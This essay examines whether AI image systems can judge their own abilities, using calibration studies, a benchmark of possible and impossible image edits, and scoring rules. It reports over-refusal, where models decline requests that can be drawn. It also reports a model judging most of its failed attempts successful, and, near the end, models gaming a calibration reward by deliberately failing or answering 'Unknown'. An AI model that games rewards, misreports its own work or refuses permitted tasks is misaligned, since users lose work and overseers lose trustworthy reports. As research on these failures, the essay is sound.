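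Two tasks that Suvarna and colleagues use as illustrations show that a model's forecast may or may not reflect its own abilities. On one, which involved a login service, Qwen and GLM each forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none, so Qwen's forecast looks like a good estimate of how a strong model would do. On the other, GLM forecast 96% and succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts, while Qwen forecast 18% and succeeded in one. Qwen correctly predicted that it would struggle, but when it reviewed its 32 attempts, it judged 31 of them successful. A model can therefore be roughly right about a task beforehand and badly wrong about the finished work. The reverse happens when an image system sees a tilt only once the map exists.

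Three models, two of them closely related, are too few to establish a trend, but the results suggest a specific risk for image systems. If a text model judges whether its system can draw a flat map by how simple the task sounds, it will be too confident when that system has an unusual weakness.

### Rating one's skill at a kind of task

A model that says it cannot draw something is judging a whole kind of task, and models seem to be worse at such judgments. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, described datasets to four models and told them what to predict from each, such as whether a flight would be late. Each model estimated how well it would do, either by rating itself on a scale or by guessing its score. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's results on 31 datasets.

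For the three smaller models, the ratings were unrelated to the results. The ratings from GPT-4o, the strongest model, had what Ren and colleagues call a nontrivial correlation with its performance. This somewhat supports the view that self-knowledge grows with ability, but one model from 2024 is weak evidence, and Barkan and colleagues found no such growth in the GPT family.

The models' behaviour was a better guide to their performance than their self-ratings were. Ren and colleagues had each model make predictions for many rows of a dataset and measured how widely the predicted probabilities were spread, which did not require knowing the right answers. A model that gave almost every row the same probability usually did badly. For each of the four models, this spread was the best predictor of performance that they tried, and for GPT-4o it accounted for about 60% of the variation in results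 across the datasets.

Skill at one task also did not reliably predict skill at a similar one. The researchers had the models predict different columns of the same dataset, and for GPT-4o-mini, differences between datasets accounted for only 19% of the variation in performance. Differences between columns within a dataset accounted for the rest. If image systems are as uneven, "I can't make maps" is too broad a claim to be right very often. A claim about flat maps of islands, in a certain style and with a certain number of labels, would be more likely to be right.

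### Reports of internal states

Another kind of introspection experiment can sound like evidence about ability. The best-known example is Jack Lindsey's *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models*, which uses concept injection, in which a researcher plants a concept in a model's internal activity and checks whether the model reports it. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites several later studies of the same question. One reports that models recognise random noise applied to their internal activity, another describes their introspection as "content-agnostic", and a third offers a "reality check" on whether they can introspect at all.

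Accurately reporting an internal state is different from predicting an ability. A text model might correctly report that the concept of a mountain is active while it writes a prompt for a map. To predict whether the map will be flat, it would also need information about how often maps made in that state come out with raised relief. A text model with no access to its internal states could make this prediction quite well from a list of past results. So even if concept injection works as its supporters hope, it can't establish whether "I can't draw flat maps" is reliable.

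### Forecasts about pictures

All the forecasts so far concern text or code. No published study appears to have asked an image system to estimate its chance of drawing something, had it draw the thing many times, and compared the estimate with the results. Several studies have done something similar, and they suggest that information about likely success exists in and around image generators.

Programs outside the image system can estimate which prompts will be hard. In *PQPP*, Poesina, Costache and colleagues (2024) had people judge how well image generators handled a large set of prompts, then tested programs that predict those judgements, some of them before any image is generated. A text model's forecasts would have to be more accurate than those of such a program to show privileged self-knowledge.

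*Naïve PAINE* (2026) describes an add-on for diffusion models. It uses the encoded prompt and the random noise from which the picture will start to predict how much people will like the result. It can compare many starting points before the generator draws any of them, and it can flag difficult prompts to the user. According to the paper, the prompt sets the range of likely scores and the noise determines where in that range a picture falls.

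A text model that writes only a prompt has no access to the noise, so at best it could predict how often a given prompt works, but not whether the next map will be flat. The add-on does find usable information in the diffusion model's inputs, but it needed its own training to do so, and it predicts how much people will like a picture rather than whether the map is flat.

A unified model can also judge its own pictures after making them. *MODUS* (2026) describes a model that makes several pictures for a prompt, tries to locate the requested objects in each, and keeps the one in which it locates them most confidently. This confidence often corresponded to whether the objects were really there. It helps the model choose a picture, but it isn't a forecast because the model has it only after making the pictures.

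The confidence a model states about images also calls for caution. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures and give a confidence with each answer. The models' confidence depended little on the reasoning that led to the answer. In one model, confidence about what it saw was nearly independent of that reasoning in about 40% of cases. After training meant to improve the model's calibration, that share rose to between 82% and 90%.

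Such a model could get its percentages right on average by learning which questions tend to be hard, without checking whether its own answer was right. An image system that did the same would be as confident about a tilted island map as about a flat one.

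## Whether judging a request impossible stops the model from drawing

If "I can't draw that" expresses a judgement the model holds, that judgement should affect whether it draws. Someone who has worked out that a maze has no way through doesn't draw a route. The three explanations of the flat-map exchange predict different behaviour. If the statement is a learned conversational response, the model may draw whether or not it makes the statement. If the model detects the problem but can't use that information, it will describe the problem and draw anyway. If it has knowledge it can use, it won't draw.

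This is easier to test with impossible pictures than with flat maps, because whether an impossible picture can be drawn depends only on the request. Researchers don't first have to measure how often the system succeeds. *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a benchmark called Draw-or-Decline, which contains 1,050 pairs of image-editing requests. In each pair, one request is possible and the other is not.

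### A maze with one blocked cell

In 150 of the pairs, the picture is a maze, and the instruction is to draw a continuous red path from the start to the end through white cells, without crossing walls. The possible maze has exactly one such path. To make the impossible version, Shi and colleagues turned one cell on that path into a wall, at least four moves from either end, and searched every reachable cell to confirm that no route remained. The instruction is the same in both versions, so a model can tell them apart only by reading the maze. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) describes similar blocked mazes for language models, designed to catch both models that give up too early and models that invent a path.

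In each of the other 900 pairs, the picture is the same but the instructions differ. For example, one picture shows a car without a rear spoiler, and the impossible instruction is to coat the spoiler. An edit has to leave the rest of the picture unchanged, so the model may not add a spoiler first. Two AI models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi-K3, proposed and checked these instructions. Three people then reviewed the selected requests and replaced four.

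Shi and colleagues write Y(x, u) for the set of images that satisfy every requirement of instruction u on picture x. They call a request impossible if this set is empty and possible otherwise. The definition doesn't refer to any model, so a request stays possible even if every existing system fails at it.

They use three measures:

- Editing success is the share of possible requests for which the model produces an image in Y(x, u).
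- Refusal success is the share of impossible requests for which the model states that no solution exists and produces no image.
- The false refusal rate is the share of possible requests for which the model states that no solution exists.

A model that always draws gets zero for refusal success, and a model that always declines gets zero for editing success.

Shi and colleagues had to relax the rule for refusals because some of the models run in software that produces an image regardless of the text. They credited a written refusal even if a picture followed. The refusal rates below therefore measure how often a model wrote that a request was impossible. For the existing models, these rates overstate how often that judgement stopped the model from drawing.

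Kimi-K3 graded all the responses. On samples of 200, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 98.5% of refusals and 97.0% of edits.

### Drawing without noticing the problem

Shi and colleagues tested eight open unified models. The best editor, UniREdit-BAGEL, completed 68.4% of the possible edits and refused 0.4% of the impossible ones. The worst editor, ThinkMorph, had the highest refusal rate on impossible edits, at 1.7%. *RealBirdID*, a test of identifying birds in photographs, similarly reports that models that were better at naming species were not necessarily better at declining when the photograph didn't show enough to identify the bird.

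Some of these failures may not bother a user. Someone who asks to dry out the third pond from the left, in a picture with only one pond, might be happy to see that pond dried. But the maze instruction explicitly forbids crossing walls, and the results there were no better. UniREdit-BAGEL solved 51.3% of the possible mazes and refused none of the impossible ones. ThinkMorph was the only model to refuse any, and it refused two out of 150.

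To find out why the models went ahead, two annotators read the reasoning that five of them wrote for every impossible request. At least 96.8% of each model's responses planned an edit without acknowledging that the request couldn't be met. BAGEL and Uni-CoT usually didn't compare the instruction with the picture. UniREdit-BAGEL and UniReason described the picture, but about half of their responses described things that weren't there, such as the missing object. In 48.1% of its responses, SenseNova-U1.0 dropped the impossible part of the instruction without mentioning it and edited something that was in the picture.

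No model noted the conflict and drew anyway in more than 2.9% of its responses. UniREdit-BAGEL did so in about 30 of 1,050 responses, compared with 3 in which it concluded that the edit was impossible. In one of those roughly 30 responses, the instruction was to tilt the second wine glass from the right in a picture with a single glass. UniREdit-BAGEL wrote that the second glass was not present, then planned to show it lying on the carpet.

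These 30 cases are what we would expect if the model could detect a problem but not use that information. When UniREdit-BAGEL wrote down the conflict, it still drew the image about ten times out of eleven. But these cases are too rare to explain most of the failures. In the tasks that Yang and colleagues designed, BAGEL often reasoned its way to a good description and then drew something else, whereas here the error usually came earlier, in the reasoning.

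The annotators could judge only what the models wrote, and a network may contain information that doesn't appear in its text. Also, nobody had told these models that anything was wrong, whereas in the flat-map exchange the user had already pointed out the tilt.

### Telling the models that they may refuse

Shi and colleagues then added a sentence to every request, possible or impossible, asking the model to say so and briefly explain why if no solution existed. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures. Half of the requests were impossible, so a model that refused at random would be correct about 50% of the time.

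| Model | Possible edits completed, before and after the reminder | Impossible requests refused, before and after | Possible requests refused, after | Share of refusals that were right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniREdit-BAGEL | 68.4%, 68.3% | 0.4%, 5.2% | 0.1% | 98% |
| SenseNova-U1.0 | 64.0%, 63.9% | 0.5%, 16.9% | 5.2% | 76% |
| UniReason | 52.8%, 51.9% | 0.1%, 7.0% | 0.4% | 95% |
| Uni-CoT | 42.1%, 39.7% | 0.0%, 40.4% | 25.0% | 62% |
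| BAGEL | 36.8%, 34.7% | 0.0%, 55.0% | 28.9% | 66% |
| InternVL-U | 32.0%, 28.3% | 0.2%, 28.1% | 17.6% | 61% |
| BAGEL-Canvas | 9.8%, 2.9% | 0.0%, 16.0% | 21.3% | 43% |
| ThinkMorph | 8.0%, 5.2% | 1.7%, 57.5% | 35.6% | 62% |

Every model refused more often and completed fewer of the possible edits. The models that refused most also refused many requests they could have attempted. UniREdit-BAGEL and UniReason were nearly always right when they refused, but they still complied with at least 93% of the impossible requests.

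On the mazes, the reminder made the models more likely to refuse, but their refusals had almost no relation to whether a maze had a path. With the reminder, the eight models refused an average of 16.7% of the impossible mazes and 15.3% of the possible ones. SenseNova-U1.0, BAGEL-Canvas and ThinkMorph refused more of the possible mazes than of the impossible ones.

### When a separate model reads the request first

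Shi and colleagues also tested the divided design. A vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text but produces only text, processed the picture, reasoned about the request and wrote a new instruction. An image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, then worked from that instruction alone.

Three of the four vision-language models recognised impossible requests far more often than the unified models did, even without a reminder. The largest, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, identified 38.6% of the impossible requests. The much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B identified 53.9% and wrongly called only 1.0% of the possible requests impossible. These judgements were accurate, but the editor still drew a picture every time.

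The editor drew a picture because the pipeline gave the vision-language model no way to stop it. The model had to end its response with an instruction for the editor, whatever it had concluded. Its conclusion could therefore hardly have affected whether a picture was drawn, though a user who saw both might decide that the model hadn't meant what it wrote. When any image system calls a picture impossible and then produces one, it may not have made that judgement at all, or the judgement may have no connection to the drawing.

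Along with the reminder, Shi and colleagues let the vision-language model skip the editor by ending its response with a marker. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B then refused 83.6% of the impossible requests, but also 27.8% of the possible ones, and the pipeline's editing success fell to 48.9%. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 84.0% of the impossible requests and 57.8% of the possible ones. The experiment didn't test the marker without the reminder. The marker alone might have worked better, since Qwen3-VL-8B made so few false refusals without the reminder.

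### Training a model to decline

One likely reason the unified models so rarely refuse is that developers remove impossible requests from the training data. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes a screening step that accepts an instruction only if the object exists in the picture and the edit is feasible. In *Learning an Image Editing Model without Image Editing Pairs* (2025), the screening model rejects instructions that mention absent objects or are too hard for the editing model. This filtering makes sense for teaching editing, but a model trained on such data would never see an example in which the right response was to draw nothing. Neither paper concerns the eight models in Draw-or-Decline, so this explanation is an inference.

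Shi and colleagues tested a remedy by putting impossible requests back. Their method, VisTA, uses 38,224 pairs like those in the benchmark. For a possible request, the training example contains written reasoning that plans the edit, followed by the finished picture. For an impossible request, the reasoning explains which requirement can't be met and ends with a text marker, and no picture follows. Training minimises

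L = (1 / N_text) Σ ℓ_text + λ (1 / N_image) Σ F ℓ_image.

The first term measures the model's error in predicting the written reasoning, and the second measures its error in producing the target pictures. N_text and N_image are the numbers of text and image tokens trained on, and λ, the weight on the picture term, is 1. F is 1 for a possible request and 0 for an impossible one, so the model is trained only on the text when a request is impossible. The trained model stops when it writes the marker, so its judgement directly controls whether it draws.

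VisTA-BAGEL is a version of UniREdit-BAGEL trained for about seven more hours on eight processors. It refused 93.0% of the impossible requests without a reminder and 0.8% of the possible ones. It gave the correct reason for 91.8% of the impossible requests. Editing success rose from 68.4% to 74.3%.

Shi and colleagues also trained a version on only the possible requests. It completed 72.0% of them but refused just 0.3% of the impossible ones, so the refusals came from the impossible examples. They trained each version once and claim only that learning to refuse did not make the editing worse. In another run, they replaced the explanations for impossible requests with generic refusals. That version refused 86.6% of the impossible requests about scenes but only 41.3% of the impossible mazes, compared with 96.0% of the mazes for VisTA-BAGEL.

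They conclude that written reasoning matters most when the model must work out the answer from the picture. The difference may also arise because the same two AI models wrote the impossible instructions about scenes for both training and testing. A model could therefore learn to recognise their phrasing, such as asking for the third pond from the left when there is only one. Phrasing can't explain VisTA-BAGEL's results on the mazes, where possible and impossible requests have the same wording.

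### Recognising the impossible is not knowing one's limits

VisTA-BAGEL's judgement determines whether it draws, but it was trained to judge the request rather than its own abilities. A maze with no path, for example, is impossible for anyone to solve. The labels came from searching the maze or checking the scene, not from the model's record of successes and failures. Likewise, when grading, Shi and colleagues didn't count a response as a refusal if the model said it was unable to do the task but didn't conclude that the task had no solution.

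VisTA-BAGEL failed at 25.7% of the possible edits but refused only 0.8% of them, so in about a quarter of cases it produced a wrong picture, or none at all, without saying that the edit was impossible. Under the benchmark's rules, it was right not to refuse. If the model tended to draw maps at a tilt, the same training would still teach it to attempt a flat map every time, because a flat map can be drawn.

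The clearest evidence that the two kinds of knowledge are separate comes from a version trained without mazes. It still refused 94.0% of the impossible mazes, so its habit of checking carried over to an unfamiliar task. But it solved only 48.0% of the possible mazes, compared with 88.0% for the version that had practised on them. A model that knew its limits would have had reason to warn users about the mazes it couldn't solve, but its training didn't reward such warnings.

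Shi and colleagues don't report how many solvable mazes this version wrongly refused. It solved 48.0% of them, so it could have refused up to 52%, and it may have been refusing mazes fairly indiscriminately. The result would be stronger evidence of careful checking if the rate of wrong refusals were low.

### What commercial systems do

Several of the eight models are versions of BAGEL, so their failures aren't eight independent results. The models were editing a picture supplied by the researchers, whereas a user who asks for a flat map often supplies no picture. All eight models have openly available weights, and no published study appears to have given ChatGPT or Gemini a matched set of possible and impossible drawing requests.

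The closest test of commercial systems uses only requests that are possible to draw. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, generated prompts about coloured shapes from scenes that already satisfied every condition, which guaranteed that each prompt had a correct picture. On the 720 hardest prompts, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst did best, solving 21.4%.

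OpenAI's image models returned a picture every time. Google's sometimes returned none, often with an explanation that the prompt was contradictory or too complex. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image returned no picture for 39 of the 720 prompts, and the three newer Gemini models did so six times in total. Some of these responses also contained no text, so they may have been technical faults.

The explanations that Li and colleagues quote are wrong. One prompt specified nine red squares in one column, not all in the same row. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image called these conditions contradictory, although nine squares stacked in a column are in nine different rows. Gemini 3 Pro Image declined another prompt, stating that 19 squares wouldn't fit into a grid of 12 cells, but only ten of them had to go in the grid. In both cases the mistaken judgement stopped the drawing, so these systems can act on a conclusion that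 a picture is impossible, even when that conclusion is wrong.

A third response is an inability claim like the one imagined in the flat-map exchange. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image declined a long prompt with the explanation that it was "unable to keep track of that many rules". Li and colleagues count this as an error, since the picture was possible and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image drew it correctly. The claim was still quite plausible for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which solved only about 8 of the 720 prompts. But it drew wrong pictures for roughly 670 others without declining, and a model that kept track of its own limits would have declined far more often.

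Commercial systems also withhold pictures for reasons unrelated to feasibility. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a study of stereotypes in generated images, reports that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for GPT Image 2. Among requests about race, Nano Banana 2's rate was 44.0%. One prompt it refused on all three attempts was for a picture of Bangladesh's social environment toward women. Nano Banana 2 can therefore decline to draw, and often does when the subject is sensitive.

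On ordinary mazes, by contrast, commercial systems produce many bad pictures. Seedream 5.0 Pro, Nano Banana 2.0 and GPT Image 2 scored only about 29 to 33 on the maze tasks in *GenPuzzle* (2026). In *MMGR* (2025), two older Google models drew through walls in 12.5% to 47.5% of mazes, depending on the model and the type of maze. If such a model crossed a wall in a maze with no path, a tester couldn't tell from the picture whether it had missed the blockage or was bad at mazes in general. The tester would also need the model's written judgement and its results on the matching maze that had a path.

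The Draw-or-Decline mazes would be a good test of ChatGPT. In OpenAI's developer interface, the chat model decides when to call the image model, so it can stop before drawing, which the vision-language models could not do in the pipelines that included no reminder. OpenAI's image models always returned a picture, but if Li and colleagues called them directly, there was no chat model to decline, so the results show little about how ChatGPT would respond.

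## What a calibrated self-assessment would require

A text model can recognise a blocked maze by reading it, but to state its system's chance of drawing a flat map, it needs information about how often that system succeeds. Anyone checking the statement needs a way to score forecasts and enough maps to measure the success rate.

### Three scores for a set of forecasts

Suppose that before each of N attempts at a flat map, a system states the probability q that the map will come out flat. Let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses three standard scores for numbers like these.

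**Expected calibration error** (ECE) measures how far the forecasts are from the success rates. The tester sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and calculates

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |success rate in the bin − average forecast in the bin|,

where n is the number of forecasts in a bin and the sum runs over all the bins. A perfectly calibrated system scores 0.

The **Brier score** is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

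Brier = (1 / N) Σ (q − y)².

A lower score is better. A 50% forecast that the map will be flat adds 0.25 to the sum whatever happens. A 100% forecast adds nothing if the map is flat and 1 if it is tilted.

**AUROC** compares every success with every failure:

AUROC = (pairs in which the success had the higher forecast + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs.

The Brier score has a property that matters later for training. If a request's true chance of success is p, the expected score of a forecast q is

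p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term comes from chance in how the drawing turns out, which a forecast based on the request can't remove. The second is smallest when q equals p, so a forecaster can't improve its expected score by reporting a q above or below p. Statisticians call a score like this a proper scoring rule.

### A worked example with 100 maps

In an invented example, an image system receives 100 requests for flat maps. Fifty are for easy street plans, which it gets right 80% of the time, and fifty are for mountainous islands, which it gets right 20% of the time. It draws one map per request and matches these rates exactly, producing 40 flat street plans and 10 flat islands.

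| Forecast for street plans, for islands | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 80%, 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 95%, 60% | 0.275 | 0.251 | 0.80 |
| 0%, 0% ("I cannot draw flat maps") | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100%, 100% ("here is your flat map") | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Calibration alone is not enough. The forecaster that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated, since half of the maps come out flat, but its forecast is 30 points off for every request and doesn't help a user choose between a street plan and an island.

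The forecaster that gives street plans 80% and islands 20% is also calibrated, and it distinguishes requests that are more likely to succeed from those that are less likely. There are 50 × 50 = 2,500 ways to pair a success with a failure. In 1,600 pairs, the success is a street plan and the failure is an island, so the success had the higher forecast. Another 800 pairs are ties, which count as half, so the total is 2,000 / 2,500 = 0.80. The forecaster's Brier score of 0.16 comes entirely from chance in the outcomes, because 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both kinds of request.

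The third forecaster ranks the requests just as well but is overconfident, as most of the language models in the coding experiments were. Its Brier score is slightly worse than that of a constant 50% forecast. A developer with a record of its results could correct this by replacing its 95% forecasts with 80% and its 60% forecasts with 20%. This kind of correction wouldn't help the first forecaster, because it gives the same forecast for every request.

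When 50 of the 100 maps come out flat, "I cannot draw flat maps" and "here is your flat map" get identical scores, and the denial is no more informative than the promise. The denial would get a better Brier score if the model were weaker. If only 20 maps had come out flat, the Brier score would be 0.20 for the denial and 0.80 for the promise, but the AUROC would still be 0.50 for both.

A model can achieve a good AUROC without assessing itself. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a language model to state, at each step of a long task, its chance of eventually succeeding. Its AUROC on recorded attempts was between 0.68 and 0.85 in three simulated environments. A simple formula that used only the step number and the length of the output scored between 0.79 and 0.86, and matched or beat the trained model in two of the three. A map test needs similarly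 simple baselines, because if the word "mountain" in a request predicts failure as well as the text model does, the model's forecasts may reflect little more than that word.

Hathidara also distinguishes knowing which tasks will fail from knowing which attempts at the same task will fail. In the worked example, the forecaster's entire 0.80 comes from telling street plans from islands. Among the islands alone, it scores 0.50 because it cannot predict which ten will come out flat.

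### How many failures support "I can't"

If a system's true success rate at making flat maps is 20%, three independent attempts all fail with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. About half of the users who tried three times would therefore receive only tilted maps, and they may find the claim "I can't make flat maps" convincing even though the system sometimes succeeds.

Twenty failures in twenty tries are much better evidence, since at a success rate of 20% this happens only about 1.2% of the time. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible after n straight failures, we can look for the rate at which such a run would have a 5% chance:

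upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model fails all twenty attempts at a drawing, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 13.9%. After three straight failures the bound is 63%, so three failures rule out very little. Getting it below 5% takes 59 straight failures, and below 1% takes 299. These bounds come from the one-sided version of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Barkan and colleagues used to estimate how profitably models accepted contracts. The two-sided version gives a slightly higher bound, about 17% after twenty failures.

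Twenty failed attempts support the claim "I rarely manage this", but no realistic number of failures would support "never". The limit that these failures place on the success rate applies only to the wording, image model and settings used in those attempts.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but retries in one conversation usually aren't. According to *MTEdit* (2026), the most common kind of multi-turn editing starts each turn from the previous turn's picture, and errors accumulate when the editor was designed for single edits. *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) demonstrates this by repeatedly instructing models to leave a picture unchanged. The picture still gets worse because each output becomes the next input. An edited map could inherit its tilt from the previous version in the same way.

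Suppose that in half of all conversations each map has a 40% chance of being flat, while in the other half something early on locks in the tilt and every retry fails. The average success rate is still 20%. But the chance of twenty failures in one conversation is now about 50%, because half of all conversations always fail. Twenty fresh conversations with one map each would still all fail only 1.2% of the time. A user who sees repeated failures in one chat therefore learns much more about that chat than about the system.

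### Preparing a test with flat maps

The test begins with a definition of a flat map that different people would apply the same way. "Seen from straight above" is not specific enough, because atlases often shade hillsides to suggest relief and many maps mark mountains with small symbols drawn from the side. One workable rule would fail a map if it shows a horizon or the edge of a globe, if the far coast is visibly shrunk by distance, or if land rises from the surface and hides what is behind it. Shading and small symbols would pass. Two people would grade a trial batch by this rule, and the tester would revise the rule until they rarely disagreed.

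The requests have to range from easy to hard, because forecasts can't separate successes from failures if every request succeeds or every request fails. *FineGRAIN* (2025), a benchmark of the ways image generators fail, shows that a tester can control difficulty quite finely. The rate of rendering requested text correctly fell from 52% at three tokens to about 14% at ten and zero at fifty. In requests for flat maps, the tester could vary the height of the mountains, the amount of scenery in the description, or the style, from road atlas to treasure map.

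It also helps to run a trial on two image systems first and keep plenty of requests for the test that only one of them handles well, since only those can reveal knowledge of a particular system. Some differences in the trial will be due to luck, so the test itself needs new pictures.

### Running the test

The system would make its forecasts before drawing anything, in conversations separate from those used for drawing. Suvarna and colleagues asked each model for five forecasts per task and averaged them to even out random variation between replies. The question should specify a single attempt, because "Can you draw this?" could mean succeeding once in twenty tries. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026) provides a useful example of the wording. Its prompt asks for the chance of success in one direct attempt, without tools or self-correction,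 and tells the model not to start solving the problem.

A system may give its self-assessment in words. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) had models rate their finished answers on a scale of ten phrases, each with a range attached, from "No chance" for 0–10% to "Almost certain" for 90–100%. The same scale would work for forecasts, where "I can't" would count as a probability below 10%.

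The system then draws each request perhaps twenty times, each time in a new conversation with the same wording, image model and settings. For 100 requests, that makes 2,000 pictures. The tester saves the revised prompt behind each picture to separate poor instructions from poor drawing. Twenty maps of the same island give a good estimate of the success rate for that request, but they test only one forecast. Suvarna and colleagues therefore estimated their uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, and a map test should likewise resample whole requests.

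People grade the maps in random order, without seeing the conversation or the forecast. An AI could grade most of the maps if it agreed with people on a sample, but it may not. In *EdiVal-Agent* (2025), vision-language models kept giving edited pictures quality scores above 50 out of 100 even when the second and third edits had left obvious artifacts. The system's own text model should also grade the maps, in new conversations without any complaint from a user, to test whether it can see a tilt that nobody has pointed out.

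Next, the tester asks the text model how likely image models in general are to succeed at each request, and asks other text models how likely this particular system is to succeed. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* used the second comparison for maths problems, replacing "you" in the prompt with the name of the model that would attempt them. Blandfort and Pawar found that answers about models in general were about as accurate as self-reports, so an accurate forecast is little evidence of self-knowledge without this comparison.

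Programs can act as outside observers too. For forecasts, the tester could use a prompt-difficulty predictor like the one Poesina and colleagues tested. For finished pictures, *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a program trained to spot wrong answers from language models. On 3,750 pictures from five image generators, it separated faithful pictures from unfaithful ones with an AUROC of 0.736 without training on such pictures and 0.953 with it. If the text model judged its own maps no better than a program like this, its admissions of error could be accurate without any privileged knowledge.

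The false accusations follow, with the graders' verdicts separating the flat maps from the tilted ones.

The tester then asks for new forecasts after a few attempts at the same request, giving accurate verdicts on the earlier maps in some conversations and false ones in others. If the forecasts fall as much after a false report of failure as after a real failure, they depend on what the user says. The tester should also ask for a forecast for an unrelated map, such as a street plan. After several tilted islands, a system that has learned something about drawing islands will lower its forecast more for islands than for street plans. If it lowers both equally, it has only become more cautious.

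Finally, the tester lets the system choose between drawing a map and declining. If a tilted map loses as many points as a flat one gains, drawing raises the expected score only when the chance of success is above 50%, so the tester can check whether the system's choices match its forecasts. To see whether the system's judgement affects its drawing, the tester runs two sets of retries in new conversations. One set uses only the original request, and the other adds a correction that the text model wrote after looking at a failed map. If the system can use what it sees, the second set should contain more flat maps.

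### What each view predicts

The three views share the definition, the repeated drawing and the blind grading, which only establish how often the system succeeds. They differ on the other steps.

| Step | Learned conversation | Sight of the error without control | Partial self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before drawing | Repeats common opinion about image models, or promises success every time | Need not be better than common opinion, since there is no picture to look at | Is higher for requests that succeed, though perhaps too high overall |
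| Forecasts about image models in general, and from other models | Are as accurate as the system's own | Are probably as accurate as the system's own | Are less accurate where image systems differ |
| Grading its own maps without a complaint | May be poor | Is close to the human verdicts | Need not be good |
| False accusation | Agrees about as often as with a true one | Usually rejects it | Need not reject it |
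| New forecast after verdicts | Falls after any complaint | Falls after real failures, because it can see them | Falls after real failures, mostly for similar maps |
| Choice to draw or decline | Has little to do with the forecast | Usually draws, even when it expects a tilt | Declines more of the requests that would fail |
| Retry with its own correction | No better than an ordinary retry | No better than an ordinary retry | May be better |

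A large difference between the model's responses to true and false accusations would count against the learned-conversation view. Forecasts that were more accurate than both the general answers and those of other models would also be hard to explain on this view.

The view that the system can detect its errors but can't use that information to fix them would be wrong if the text model couldn't tell flat maps from tilted ones without a hint from the user, or if its corrections made the retries much more successful.

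The claim that the system has partial self-knowledge would lose most of its support if its forecasts were no better than the general forecasts on requests where the two image systems differ. A system could also forecast well and still draw every map it predicted it would get wrong. It would then have the knowledge but not use it to decide whether to draw or decline.

### Graded records of the system's own pictures

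Developers don't appear to train image systems for calibrated self-assessment. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) points out that image generators learn to always produce an image, so they cannot signal that they lack the knowledge a request needs. A forecast of success would have to come from the text model or an added component, and either would need a record of what the generator draws.

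In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) used such a record to train six open language models to decide, before answering a question, whether to attempt it or pass it to a stronger model. Each model first tried every question five times. A maths question counted as solvable if at least one answer was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. Reinforcement learning then rewarded decisions that matched these labels. For an image system, the labels would come from grading several maps per request.

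As in the worked example, matching the overall success rate was not enough. One version of Qwen3-4B, trained on explanations written by a stronger model, chose to attempt 82.4% of the maths questions and could solve 81.8%. Yet only 79.0% of its decisions were right, so it would have done slightly better by attempting every question. The version trained by reinforcement learning made the right decision 87.8% of the time.

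Yang and colleagues also found signs that the models had learned something about themselves. They tested two Qwen models, trained on maths or science, on 722 programming problems and used another model, OLMoE, for comparison. After allowing for how often OLMoE solved each problem, the Qwen models' decisions correlated with their own success rates at between 0.22 and 0.32. The correlation with OLMoE's success rates, after allowing for their own, was only 0.04 to 0.09. This is the pattern expected from partial self-knowledge, but OLMoE was the only outside model in the comparison, so the Qwen models could have learned which problems are hard for Qwen models in general.

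The record has to be renewed whenever the image generator changes. An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests why. They had Qwen3-8B, a model trained on its own results, decide which questions the weaker Qwen3-1.7B should attempt. The share of questions it chose was 11 percentage points higher than the share the weaker model could solve. When the weaker model's own training guided the choice, the gap was 0.3 points. Other pairings showed smaller differences. But a new image generator is usually better than the old one, so an outdated record would more often make the text model too pessimistic.

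Training a model to describe an ability can also change that ability, as happened in Blandfort and Pawar's fine-tuning experiments. In the study by Yang and colleagues, models that learned the bare labels from examples kept on average only 34% of their original performance in maths and 20% in science, while reinforcement learning left performance about the same. The researchers retested every model after training and judged its decisions against the new results. Image systems need the same retesting even if the generator is unchanged, because a retrained text model may write different prompts.

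### Rewards for honest forecasts

If training rewards only successful pictures, the system loses nothing by predicting success every time. If training scores only the forecasts, the system can do well by failing predictably. A calibrated forecaster expects a Brier penalty of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success, so the penalty is zero when failure is certain. A text model that writes its own image prompts could therefore get a perfect score by asking for a tilted map and forecasting a 0% chance that it will be flat.

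*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports equivalent behavior in language models. When a small Qwen model was rewarded only for its Brier score, or only for a similar logarithmic score, it answered almost every question wrongly. In training runs where the model could earn a high reward by answering wrongly with low confidence, it sometimes replied only "Unknown" and gave a confidence of 0.

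Damani and colleagues avoid this by adding a point for success:

R = y − (q − y)².

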